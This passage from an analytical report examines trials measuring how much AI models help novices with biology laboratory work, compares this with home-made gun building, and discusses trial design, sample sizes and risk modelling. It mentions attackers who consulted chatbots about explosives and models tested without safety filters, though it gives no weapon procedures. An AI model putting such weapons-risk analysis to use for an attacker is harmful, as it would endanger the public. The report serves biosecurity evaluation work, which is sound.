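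Three of the five people with ChatGPT produced the protein, compared with two of the five without it. With five successes in all, one group had to come out ahead even if AI had no effect. Three people with ChatGPT got through all three days on their first attempt, compared with one person without it, which is a larger difference but still only two people.

The observers saw that ChatGPT gave false details about the particular machines in the laboratory, which confused the volunteers. Some volunteers disliked being interrupted by its questions, and some had trouble pointing the camera at their work. A colleague in the same room would have known the machines and could have seen the work without a camera.

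These problems come partly from the interface, so better cameras and software could reduce them even if the model knew no more biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that a model can do more when people connect it to software that lets it plan and use tools. Neither trial tested a system designed for novices at a bench.

### Computer-based tasks

AI helps novices much more when the task is to answer questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared people using several AI models with people using only the internet on eight sets of biology problems. The study was a project of SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. The models were from roughly the same period as those in the Active Site trial.

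Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to more than 17% with it, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. By either measure, the effect is far larger than anything Active Site found.

Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22%. The exception was a molecular biology test, on which experts scored 33% and novices with AI scored 25%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have scored higher with more time.

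Only ten novices, from subjects such as English and philosophy, took the written tests. Each answered many questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds did the longer computer tasks. Some participants had tested AI models before, so they may have used them better than a typical beginner would.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. In molecular biology, the models alone scored 49%, almost twice the score of novices with AI. Novices must sometimes have ignored good advice, asked poor questions or chosen the wrong answer when the models disagreed. About half of the novices expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers.

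AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper the task was based on, and they suspect this removed the need to search for it. If so, the paper supplied much of what AI would otherwise have provided. But some models refused to help, and the participants' instructions were missing a section, so the result is hard to interpret.

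Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of AI users gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. These users may not have got every answer they wanted, but if refusals had blocked many people, more would probably have mentioned it.

### Why troubleshooting scores did not predict laboratory results

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on Virology Capabilities Test questions chosen to match their own specialties. A few months later, novices with access to o3 did no better on the core tasks in Active Site's trial than novices without it. In an analysis published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, one of the trial's organisers points out that a trial measures both how capable the model is and how well people use it. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, measures only the model.

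One difference is that the expert who wrote a troubleshooting question has already picked out the relevant facts and described them in the correct vocabulary. A novice at a bench has to notice those facts first and, like a beginner on a gun forum, may leave out the one that matters.

Novices have to recognise when an answer is wrong. If ChatGPT describes a button that a machine doesn't have, an expert can see the mistake, but the volunteers at Los Alamos couldn't easily tell whether ChatGPT was wrong or they were looking in the wrong place.

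The format of a test also matters. On the Virology Capabilities Test, people and models pick out the true statements from a list, so they don't have to think of a diagnosis themselves. In August 2025, OpenAI used a more demanding test, which turned 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory procedures into questions with short written answers. Every model it tested, including o3, scored below the median PhD scientist's 42%. The two tests cover different kinds of laboratory work, so the format may explain only part of the difference in results. In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on the written test, slightly above the median scientist but below the 54% the scientists scored as a group.

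A novice who gets a correct answer also still has to do the physical work. Someone may know that they are handling cells too roughly without knowing what gentle handling feels like. A laboratory task also requires many correct decisions in a row, while benchmarks score each one separately. If a novice gets each of ten decisions right 90% of the time, and one mistake ruins the experiment, only about 35% of experiments will succeed.

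Lack of manual skill can't explain the whole gap, because the models also made errors in their written advice on molecular cloning. A high score in virology did not guarantee good advice on a different task. Newer models may no longer make some of these errors, in which case AI would help more with cloning even if beginners' manual skills stayed the same.

### Company trials

Companies have mostly tested whether AI helps people write plans. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only one of seven leading AI companies, Anthropic, had reported a trial comparing people with and without its model. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The count probably covers only recent models, since OpenAI had published a planning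 trial with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students in January 2024. In OpenAI's trial, AI raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant.

Anthropic has since tested more capable models with people who have more training. Its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote virology protocols. Those with AI earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those who had only the internet. Even the best protocols were not fully workable. The result is good evidence that AI helps trained people write better protocols, but nobody tried the protocols in a laboratory.

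In June 2026, Anthropic reported exercises with Claude Mythos 5. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, worked on a biological attack scenario. In a chemical exercise, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Those with the model did better, but some of its procedures would still have needed a trained chemist. The model's made-up figures were presented as confidently as those it had found in a source, so users had to check the calculations themselves.

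In another exercise, six PhD biologists each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours to plan a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist produced better plans than all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but every team used the model, so there is no measured time saving to check this against. The exercise suggests that AI can replace some specialist knowledge in planning, but it had no laboratory stage to test whether the plans would work.

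Anthropic found it difficult to say whether Mythos 5 had reached the company's threshold for significantly helping people with a basic technical background, and decided to apply the stronger protections anyway. In its report on the less capable Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the model's help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons as limited, with some uncertainty. Both models are much newer than those in the Active Site trial. No comparable laboratory trial with novices seems to have been published for the 2026 models, so it is unclear how much of the progress in planning carries over to laboratory work.

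### Chatbots and home-made weapons

No published controlled trial appears to have compared people building guns with and without AI. In many countries the participants would be committing a crime. Even where gunmaking is legal, an ethics board would be unlikely to approve a trial in which beginners fire guns that may explode.

Some attackers have consulted chatbots about other home-made weapons. In January 2025, police in Las Vegas said that a US Army soldier who had blown up a vehicle outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's answers contained publicly available information and warnings against harmful or illegal activity. Later that year, US prosecutors said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

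These cases don't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the two men would have done with only a search engine. The soldier had also served in the special forces, so he was not a typical novice. Like the arrest records, these cases mostly leave out people who asked for help and failed.

The laboratory trials can't fill this gap directly, because gunmaking differs from biology in ways that could make AI more or less useful. Wrong advice should waste less time in gunmaking than it did in molecular cloning, because feedback is faster. But an AI system that answers as well as a good forum member would add little for somebody like Jim Holmgren, who had people to ask. It might add more for somebody who is afraid to ask anyone, although a chatbot can also leave a record police could find.

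## Designing an uplift study

Researchers can learn from home gunmakers without asking anyone to build a gun. The ways gunmakers fail, and the ways some eventually succeed, suggest several changes to trials that use harmless tasks. Most of these changes would make a trial longer, bigger or more expensive, so few teams could make them all at once.

### Measuring every step

Counts of Liberator downloads and shootings can't show where people dropped out in between, and neither can a trial that records only who finishes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. Recovery matters a great deal in gunmaking. In the 2023 Lausanne experiment, none of the six designs fired on the first try, but all eventually did.

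Careless records can lead a study to misidentify the obstacle. In Active Site's trial, 56 of the 77 people with AI appeared to have chosen the right materials for molecular cloning, but only 12 produced the right result, which suggested a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues later checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used materials and a method that could have worked in their last attempt. The success rate for the laboratory work was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56), and planning and bad advice explained more of the failures than it had seemed.

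Step-by-step results are also easy to misread. Random assignment makes the two whole groups comparable, but not the people in each group who reach a later step. If AI gets weaker participants through the planning, the people in the AI group who reach the bench will be less skilled on average than those in the control group who do, and AI may seem useless there even if it helps.

The Los Alamos researchers suggest dividing the task into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Everyone then tries every segment, so the groups stay comparable, but this design can't show whether anyone could do the whole task. A trial could have participants work straight through first and attempt the separate segments afterwards, though this would take more weeks in the laboratory.

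Measuring 20 steps also gives chance 20 opportunities to produce a striking result, so researchers should name one main outcome before they start.

### Recording reliability

A trial that stops at the first success would count all six Lausanne guns as working, although none could fire again without new parts. It would also pass the Halle attacker's main gun, which apparently fired in a test and later jammed in the street.

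Suppose the harmless task is to build a mechanical clock from printed and handmade parts. The study could count a clock that ticks for a minute as a first success and one that keeps time for a week as reliable. AI might help participants reach only one of these milestones, since finding an intermittent fault takes more diagnosis than getting the hands to move.

Active Site's trial already tested reliability in cell culture by requiring participants to keep their cells healthy through three consecutive rounds of growth. At Los Alamos, seven of the ten volunteers eventually completed the three-day procedure, but the laboratory found the intended protein in only five of their samples. The other two volunteers had apparently completed every step but failed to make the protein, which nobody would have known without testing the samples.

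Requiring three successes in a row instead of one lowers the pass rate. Someone who gets a procedure right half the time will pass the stricter test only 12.5% of the time. Fewer passes usually mean that the trial needs more people, so it makes sense to record both outcomes and choose the main one according to the threat. A single success is the better measure for an assassin, who may need only one shot, and repeated success is better for a group that wants a stockpile.

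### Choosing an easier route

Home gunmakers made much of their progress by changing the gun. Parts-kit builders left the hardest work to factories, and the FGC-9's designers avoided parts that Europeans couldn't legally buy. A trial that prescribes one method would miss this kind of progress, including any that comes from an AI suggesting an easier method.

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run uplift trials. One pointed out that studies can't be done without restricting the possible routes, and that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. The point has some force in biology, where Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, a trial of a harder route could find that AI makes no difference and still be a poor guide to the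 danger.

One remedy is to set a goal and leave the method open. The clock could have any mechanism, as long as it keeps time and the participant didn't buy it ready-made. Active Site partly did this by giving participants goals without instructions, but the goals, such as producing a particular kind of virus, ruled out most alternative methods.

Letting participants choose their own designs makes results harder to compare. If half of the AI group builds a simpler clock, a higher success rate could come from better advice about building or from the simpler design. Researchers would have to record which design each person chose and when they changed it. In a biology laboratory, staff would also have to check every new method for safety, which may be a good reason to offer a short list of approved methods.

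### Retries and time

One of the Lausanne designs took about 20 tries to fire. A trial that had allowed five would have called it a failure.

The number of attempts also affects the measured uplift. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, and AI raises this to 15%.

| Attempts allowed | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
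| 5 | 41% | 56% | 15 points |
| 20 | 88% | 96% | 8 points |

The AI is equally good in every row. With one attempt it has little time to matter, and with 20 most people succeed without it. (Real people learn from their failures, so their chances wouldn't stay constant.) Researchers should therefore report success after each attempt or each week, not only at the end.

Active Site set no limit on attempts but ended its trial after eight weeks, while Jim Holmgren, the Swedish extremist, still had three unfinished guns after ten months. A longer trial would be closer to Holmgren's experience, but more people would drop out and the AI would change during the study. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed was still designing an experiment when they noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests. Researchers could avoid this problem if the developer agreed to give them access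 to a fixed version.

### Who takes part

Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so trials use stand-ins, usually students. The students may be smarter than a typical attacker, but they care much less about finishing and can quit after a bad week. Holmgren, by contrast, came back to the forum under three usernames.

Researchers could recruit people who have already finished a long, frustrating project alone, such as restoring an engine, and compare them with ordinary volunteers. They could also pay for results. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests that pay could imitate an attacker's motivation, but warns that it may attract people who mainly want the money, and that it must not be high enough to pressure anyone.

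A cheaper approach is to record every attempt and every decision to quit, then model what would have happened if everyone had kept going. This assumes that those who quit would have done about as well as those who stayed. They would probably have done worse, so the estimate is best treated as an upper limit.

In Active Site's internet group, people who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture, and the AI group showed a similar but less certain pattern. A trial that recruits at a leading university may therefore overstate what the public could do, with or without AI.

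Participants' experience with AI also complicates measuring uplift. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift today but much more after six months of learning to use the tools. Training all participants beforehand helps, though Active Site's four-hour course was evidently not enough to get everyone to use the models much.

### Comparison groups

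Most trials compare AI with "the internet", which can mean very different things. Holmgren's internet included a chat room where people would answer his questions. Active Site's internet group had nobody to ask, which reasonably imitated a person working in secret. But a trial like that can't show whether AI is better than the help many novices already get from other people.

Separating the effect of help from an AI system from that of help from a forum takes four groups. All four would have the same documents, videos and old forum threads. The first group would have nothing else, the second could also ask people on a forum, the third could also ask an AI system, and the fourth could do both.

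| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Forum against documents only | What answers from people add to written instructions |
| AI against documents only | What AI adds for somebody with nobody to ask |
| AI against forum | Whether AI is better or worse than existing human help |
| Both against forum | What AI adds for a member of a community |
| Both against AI | What people add for somebody who already uses AI |

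If 5% of people finish with documents only and 10% finish in each of the other three groups, a trial with just the documents and AI groups would show that AI doubles the success rate. That would be true for a loner, but AI would have added nothing for somebody like Holmgren.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) offers a small precedent for varying the source of know-how. In its online experiment, novice tutors randomly received different written versions of experts' tacit knowledge, then replied to five conversations in which a student had just made a mistake. The task was harmless and cheap to repeat, but the tutors only had to write, so the experiment can't show how well such guidance works for manual skills.

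A forum is harder to provide to study participants than a chatbot. Researchers would need experienced helpers, and paid helpers might answer faster and more patiently than real strangers, who sometimes don't answer at all. The helpers might also quietly ask an AI system, which would turn the forum group into a second AI group. Researchers could have the helpers work on monitored computers and set a realistic delay before each reply.

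Forum members also learn from one another. If one participant solves a problem, 20 others can read the answer, so their results are no longer independent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomisation to match this kind of spillover, which here means creating many small forums and randomising each forum as a unit. Letting each person write privately to a helper would prevent the spillover but remove much of what makes a forum useful.

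People in the control group may use AI anyway. This is easier than cheating in a drug trial, where the control group usually can't get the drug. Active Site blocked AI on its own computers and network, but four of the 76 people in its internet group still reported using it occasionally. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions. A sensible suggestion from Paskov and colleagues' interviews is to offer an amnesty after the trial to people who admit to cheating.

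The right comparison group depends on the threat. People can ask others for help with ordinary laboratory techniques, so a group with access to a forum is a fair comparison for those. Hardly anyone could openly ask strangers for help with the later stages of a biological weapon, so for harmless tasks that stand in for those stages, a group with only documents would be more realistic.

### AI compared with a forum for troubleshooting

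An AI system answers in seconds, while a forum may take hours or days. This speed matters more when the user can test the advice quickly. A clockmaker can try again the same afternoon, but a novice whose cells need a week to show whether a change worked gains little from getting advice a few hours sooner.

AI is also more private than a forum, at least with respect to other people, so a beginner may ask it something too embarrassing or suspicious to post in public. A trial with a harmless task can measure the effect of embarrassment but not of secrecy, because the participants have nothing to hide. The drawback of privacy is that later readers can't find the answers, as they can on a forum.

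Both kinds of helper can look at photographs, but only if novices send them. Many people in Active Site's AI group never did, and those who uploaded more pictures were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Forum members often ask for another picture from a different angle, so a trial should count how often each kind of helper asks for missing information. Tests of the models alone are also improving. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw laboratory data, because tests built on pictures chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. Such a test can show whether a model understands a bad photograph, but it doesn't measure whether a novice would think to send one.

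AI systems refuse some requests. Forums have limits too, though Holmgren's questions about explosives got past the moderators. Active Site used models without their usual safety filters. This is the right way to find out what the models could do, but it may overstate how much the public versions would help an attacker. Testing a model both with and without its filters would show how much they reduce uplift, which developers need to know.

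Both forum members and AI systems can give wrong advice confidently. During early work on the Los Alamos study, ChatGPT repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Someone on a forum might make the same mistake, but another member could object, and the beginner would see the disagreement. A person using one AI system gets no such warning unless they ask a second one. To compare the two sources, researchers would have to save all the advice, have experts grade it without knowing where it came from, and check whether participants followed it. Rodriguez and colleagues' work on the old transcripts shows that this is possible and worthwhile, but it takes a lot of expert time.

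### The number of participants

Few novices complete a hard task, and rare successes require large trials. Suppose 5% finish without AI and researchers want to detect a rise to 10%. They usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. A standard approximation for the number of people per group is

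n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. With success rates of 5% and 10%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The study therefore needs about 430 people per group, or 860 in total.

Active Site had about 77 participants per group. By the same approximation, a trial of that size would detect a rise from 5% to 10% only about one time in five. The organisers planned for a much larger effect and for a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. A one-sided test would reduce the 430 participants needed per group to about 340, but it can't show that AI makes people perform worse, which is a real possibility when the advice is wrong.

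| What the trial should detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| A rise from 5% to 15% | About 140 |
| A rise from 55% to 69%, as in Active Site's cell culture task | About 185 |
| A rise from 5% to 10% | About 430 |
| The same rise, with a 0.5% risk of a false alarm | About 730 |
| That AI adds 5 points without a forum and nothing with one | About 1,000 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes the 0.5% risk as the standard for new claims about AI. The last row is for the imaginary result with four groups, so that study would need about 4,000 people in total. Shared forums would increase the numbers further. With 20 people in each forum and a modest correlation of 0.05 between their results, a group of 430 would need to grow to about 840.

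These figures make the full design unrealistic for an eight-week laboratory trial. A team could run all four groups on a cheap task such as the clock and reserve the laboratory for the one or two comparisons that matter most. It could also choose a step that more participants complete as the main outcome, or analyse how far each person got, which includes data from people who never finish.

The Los Alamos researchers reject this approach. They argue that people and conditions vary too much for formal significance tests, and that trials should aim for rich descriptions of how AI changes what people do. Their rule of thumb sets the minimum size of the AI group at one divided by the chance that an attacker quits after a failure. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of quitting, that means at least 100 people, which they link to detecting successes that occur about 1% of the time. But a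 group of 100 has only a 63% chance of containing even one such success, and the rule gives no way to tell whether AI caused it. Descriptions are good for finding out how AI helps, but a government that wants to know how much it helps still needs the larger sample sizes.

### METR's five lessons

One of the Active Site trial's organisers drew five lessons from it in an analysis for METR.

Developers have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but a good trial takes months, and four leading models came out during the trial discussed here. The analysis proposes running separate trials about every six months to check whether the faster benchmarks are still predictive. The gun evidence supports this, since police were testing Liberator pistols while hobbyists moved on to better guns. It is also a reason to repeat the group without AI, because guides and tools improve too.

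The proposal assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem. This isn't true of models that people can download. The Liberator is a fair comparison, because its files were taken down within days but copies kept circulating.

METR's second lesson is that skilled staff are scarcer than money. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two well-known biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Home gunmaking adds little to this lesson, except that a forum group would require additional skilled staff. Money would also matter more in a larger trial. At the same cost per person, a trial with 860 participants would cost almost $11 million, though the actual total should be lower because many of the costs are fixed.

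The analysis also warns that novices working alone are only one threat, and that trials with experts or teams will be much harder to run. Members of gun workshops can divide the work and teach one another, which suggests that researchers should study teams early. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly predicts that organised groups will turn information into practical ability more easily than lone actors, and recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user. A trial could randomly assign whole teams, but each team of five would then count statistically more like one participant than five.

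METR's fourth lesson is that trials have their own errors and may underestimate what AI can do in the real world. People take time to learn to use a new model, and other companies may need months to build useful tools on top of it. Gunmaking had a similar delay, with almost seven years between the Liberator and the FGC-9. A trial in the summer of 2013 would have correctly shown that the available files produced poor guns, but it would have been a bad forecast. METR also recommends registering predictions beforehand. Parry and colleagues did this for the Active Site trial, which showed how far the result was from what experts believed.

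The last lesson is to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because they take months to develop and early use reveals their faults. The gun evidence supports this, because Polymer80 had already sold huge numbers of gun kits by the time the US Supreme Court upheld regulation of the kits. However, early safeguards sometimes block legitimate scientists.

### Harmless tasks and ethics

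An uplift study can use a substitute task that requires kinds of learning similar to those involved in making a weapon, so no one needs to make a weapon or a part of one.

The Los Alamos researchers put safety first and would exclude any task in which a likely mistake could create a hazard, even if the instructions don't call for anything hazardous. The task should also be hard enough that few people succeed without AI, because a study can't measure improvement on a task that everyone completes. But a task can be too hard, as Active Site found when very few people finished its core tasks. A pilot with novices is the best way to avoid choosing a task that is too easy or too hard, because experts are poor judges of what beginners can do.

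If a task turns out too easy, the Los Alamos researchers suggest adding obstacles, such as a time limit or mislabelled samples. These would make the task harder, but the trial would then partly measure how well AI deals with mislabelled samples.

Safety and realism conflict in an uplift study. Active Site used separate tasks, none of which built on the product of another, so that nobody assembled a dangerous whole. As a result, the trial couldn't test whether participants could combine the steps. The same conflict arises with a mechanical task. A clock is a safer choice than a mechanism more like a gun, which would teach participants part of the skill that worries people.

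An independent ethics board should review the plan, as one did for both laboratory trials. Participants need to know what the study is for and be free to leave without losing the pay they have earned. These protections limit how closely any trial can imitate a determined attacker.

Researchers also need to decide in advance whether to publish. Active Site's advisory board, which included biosecurity, virology and national security experts, considered the risks of publication and approved it. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board but no authority over the design. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews, three were not expected to be published at all, and one interviewee complained that developers' reports often omit whether people had a day or a week to do the task.

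Researchers can safely publish the details readers need: who took part, what help and how much time each group had, how many people reached each step and how many quit. They can leave out the specific correction that made a dangerous procedure work. The Lausanne team did much the same when it reported that some gun files needed changes but didn't publish the changes.

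## What an uplift result says about risk

Trials like Active Site's measure how many novices finish a set of tasks with and without AI. Judging an AI system's danger also requires estimating how the tasks fit together in a whole project, how often people would try again, and how many of them would want to hurt anyone.

### Multiplying the steps

A simple model treats a project as a series of steps and multiplies their success rates. If a novice has a 60% chance of completing each of five steps, the chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. If AI raises one of the five rates to 90%, the overall chance becomes 0.6⁴ × 0.9, or 11.7%. If AI raises all five to 90%, it becomes 0.9⁵, or 59%.

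A novice who fails can try again. If each attempt independently has a 7.78% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0778)¹⁰, or about 55%.

| Success rates | One attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All five steps at 60% | 7.8% | 55% |
| One step at 90%, four at 60% | 11.7% | 71% |
| All five steps at 90% | 59% | More than 99% |

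Real steps are rarely equally hard. If one step has a 1% success rate and the other four have 90% each, the overall chance of success is 0.66%. Perfect help with the four easier steps would raise that only to 1%, while help that raised the hard step to 10% would raise it to 6.6%. Similarly, a chatbot that gives excellent advice about 3D printers does little for an FGC-9 builder who can't do the metalwork.

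*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommended studying how AI affects the whole chain of developing and using a harmful biological substance. It also concluded that the evidence at the time did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. That conclusion is two years old and based on much weaker models, but the recommendation is still sound.

### Why steps and attempts aren't independent

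People who succeed at one step are more likely to succeed at the next, because skill and patience carry over. Multiplying average success rates ignores this and so underestimates how many people finish. Suppose half of a group have a 90% chance at every step and the other half have a 30% chance. The average is 60%, which multiplied over five steps gives about 8%. But about 30% of the group would finish all five steps on their first attempt, almost four times as many.

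Retries then help less than we might expect. After ten attempts, nearly everyone in the skilled half has succeeded, but only about 2% of the others have, so 51% have succeeded overall. If everyone had an independent 30% chance on each attempt, 97% would have succeeded.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers a laboratory procedure with 14 hard steps. If people make mistakes as often as surgeons do, about 3% of the time, multiplying the success rates of the steps gives a 65% chance of completing the procedure. He warns that this estimate is too low, because a surgeon who has done ten operations successfully is probably better than average and so more likely to succeed at the eleventh.

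Attempts can also share a cause of failure. Anyone using the faulty rifle files that Jacob Duygu downloaded could have failed ten times for the same reason. But people also learn from failure, as the Lausanne scientists did when they got all six of their guns to fire.

Many people also quit. If half of the novices in the simple model gave up after each failure, about 14% would ever succeed instead of 55%. Righetti estimates that among people who spend at least a month trying to make a biological weapon, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. The typical forecaster he surveyed gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of making a virus within three months and 7% within a year. Combining these estimates, he finds that most successes would come from the few people who persist for at least a year.

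Speed could therefore matter as much as skill. If AI let people do in three months what now takes a year, about four times as many would keep trying long enough to finish.

### A null result on completion

Active Site's trial found no statistically significant difference in how many people completed the core tasks, but AI may still have had an effect. A difference is statistically significant if it would be unlikely to arise by chance alone. Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, so chance could have produced quite a large difference or hidden a real one.

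The confidence interval is more useful than a finding of "not significant" because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the core tasks, the interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A model that combined data from all the tasks gave a 78% probability that AI improved completion of the core sequence.

The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points. A standard calculation from the same counts gives a range from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. Righetti would consider an AI "lab coach" worrying if it enabled an additional 10 percentage points of science graduates to complete a full virus procedure within three months. The comparison is rough because the tasks and participants differ, but Active Site's result is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models had not reached that level. A doubling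 from 4% to 8% falls within the range, so the result is very poor evidence against it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* warns against using its result as a worst-case estimate. The same caution applies to a RAND exercise, cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI.

A null result can also hide progress. Suppose AI raises the success rate on each of four steps from 60% to 90% but leaves a fifth at 5%. The chance of completing all five rises from 0.6% to 3.3%, a fivefold increase. In a trial with 77 people per group, that would mean zero or one success without AI and two or three with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If a later model then raised the fifth step to 60%, completion would jump to 39%, which would badly surprise anyone who had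 read the earlier result as "no effect".

### Gains on single steps and high benchmark scores

The opposite mistake is to read too much into progress on one step. In Active Site's trial, the success rate for cell culture was 1.25 times as high with AI as without it. If nothing else changed, an improvement of that size would raise completion of the core tasks from 6.6% to about 8.2%.

The importance of a gain on one step depends on what the person can already do. A better chance at cell culture would matter much more to someone who can already do everything except keep cells alive, because it would raise their chance of completing the whole project.

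A high benchmark score is an even less direct measure of completion. Suppose a model diagnoses a fault correctly 90% of the time when it has all the facts. If novices supply the right facts half of the time and carry out the advice properly two thirds of the time, they fix the fault in only 30% of cases. If the model's score were 60%, they would fix it in 20%. The better score helps, but most failures occur because novices don't supply the right facts or don't carry out the advice properly.

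Low test scores were stronger evidence that a model posed little risk than high scores are that it poses a serious one. METR (2026) explains that companies could point to models doing worse than experts as a reason to think the risk was low. A model that can't answer a troubleshooting question is unlikely to help a novice solve the problem. Companies could no longer make that argument once models outscored experts on most of these tests, but the high scores didn't prove that novices could do the work with a model's help.

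### Whether novices or experts matter more

Some critics argue that novice trials measure the wrong people. Experts know what to ask, can often spot a wrong answer and may be missing only one skill, so a new model may help them long before it helps a beginner. A developer who waits for a novice trial to show an effect could add safeguards too late. Some past attackers also had expertise. Aum Shinrikyo employed microbiologists, and Bruce Ivins, whom investigators suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters, was an anthrax researcher.

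A recent disclosure by Anthropic gives this argument some support. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (CBS News, September 2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) counts five cases. But research that could support a weapon isn't necessarily part of a weapons project, and a company may notice a scientist's detailed questions more easily than a beginner's vague ones.

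The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have both a PhD in laboratory biology and enough money for the equipment, compared with about 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Experts may also gain less from AI, since it can't do much for somebody who would succeed anyway.

*Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical model of biological risk, finds that when an attack takes many steps, the most likely perpetrator is highly capable, even though less capable people are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, less capable people can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

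Suppose, for example, that there are 100 novices for every expert, and that an expert has a 90% chance of completing each step and a novice has a 30% chance. With ten steps, about 35% of experts would finish but almost no novices, so experts would account for nearly all the successes. With three steps, 73% of experts and 2.7% of novices would finish, so there would be about 3.7 successful novices for every successful expert.

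Righetti's estimates follow the same pattern. He thinks about 22,000 PhDs and 100,000 graduates could make a virus now and overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory. He also assumes a PhD is ten times as likely as a graduate to try, partly because people who know the field are more aware of the possibility. On these figures, PhDs pose roughly twice as much risk as graduates today. But in his scenario with a powerful AI coach, the PhDs' laboratory success rate rises from 20% to 40% and the graduates' from 1% to 11%. The graduates would then pose several times as much risk as the PhDs.

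If these estimates are roughly right, expert trials would give the earlier warning, while novice trials would detect the change that adds the most potential attackers. Developers need both, but nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of AI help for experts with laboratory work.

### Capability and motive

Most people who can build a gun do no harm with it. The largest Reddit forum for printed guns had 107,000 subscribers in 2024, and many of them presumably knew how to make one. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found only eight reported shootings with printed guns or parts worldwide in almost ten years. That count certainly misses some cases, and not every subscriber can build a gun, but the difference between the two numbers is still very large.

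The attack rate depends on how much AI helps the few people who want to hurt others. An uplift trial can't show how many such people there are, and neither can a count of capable hobbyists. If a chatbot doubled the number of people who could make a gun, shootings would not necessarily double, because most of the newcomers would be hobbyists too. Shootings might more than double if the chatbot mainly helped people like Jim Holmgren, who had violent plans and no legal way to get a gun.

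Righetti tried to estimate this for biological attacks by comparing them with other rare crimes. There are roughly 0.1 known plots to assassinate US presidents per million Americans a year, and he expected attempts to start an epidemic to be rarer. He then looked at past terrorists who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, and estimated about 0.01 per million science graduates a year. He eventually used 0.03.

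Forecasters in his survey gave answers ranging from about 0.01 to 100 per million for science graduates, a factor of 10,000. He suspects some misread the question. The ends of Active Site's confidence interval differ by a factor of 11. Even a perfect uplift trial would leave most of the uncertainty about attacks.

Public records don't help much, because police may not publicise plots that they stop or that people abandon. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some of the specialists he interviewed thought more than ten people a year intended to use it.

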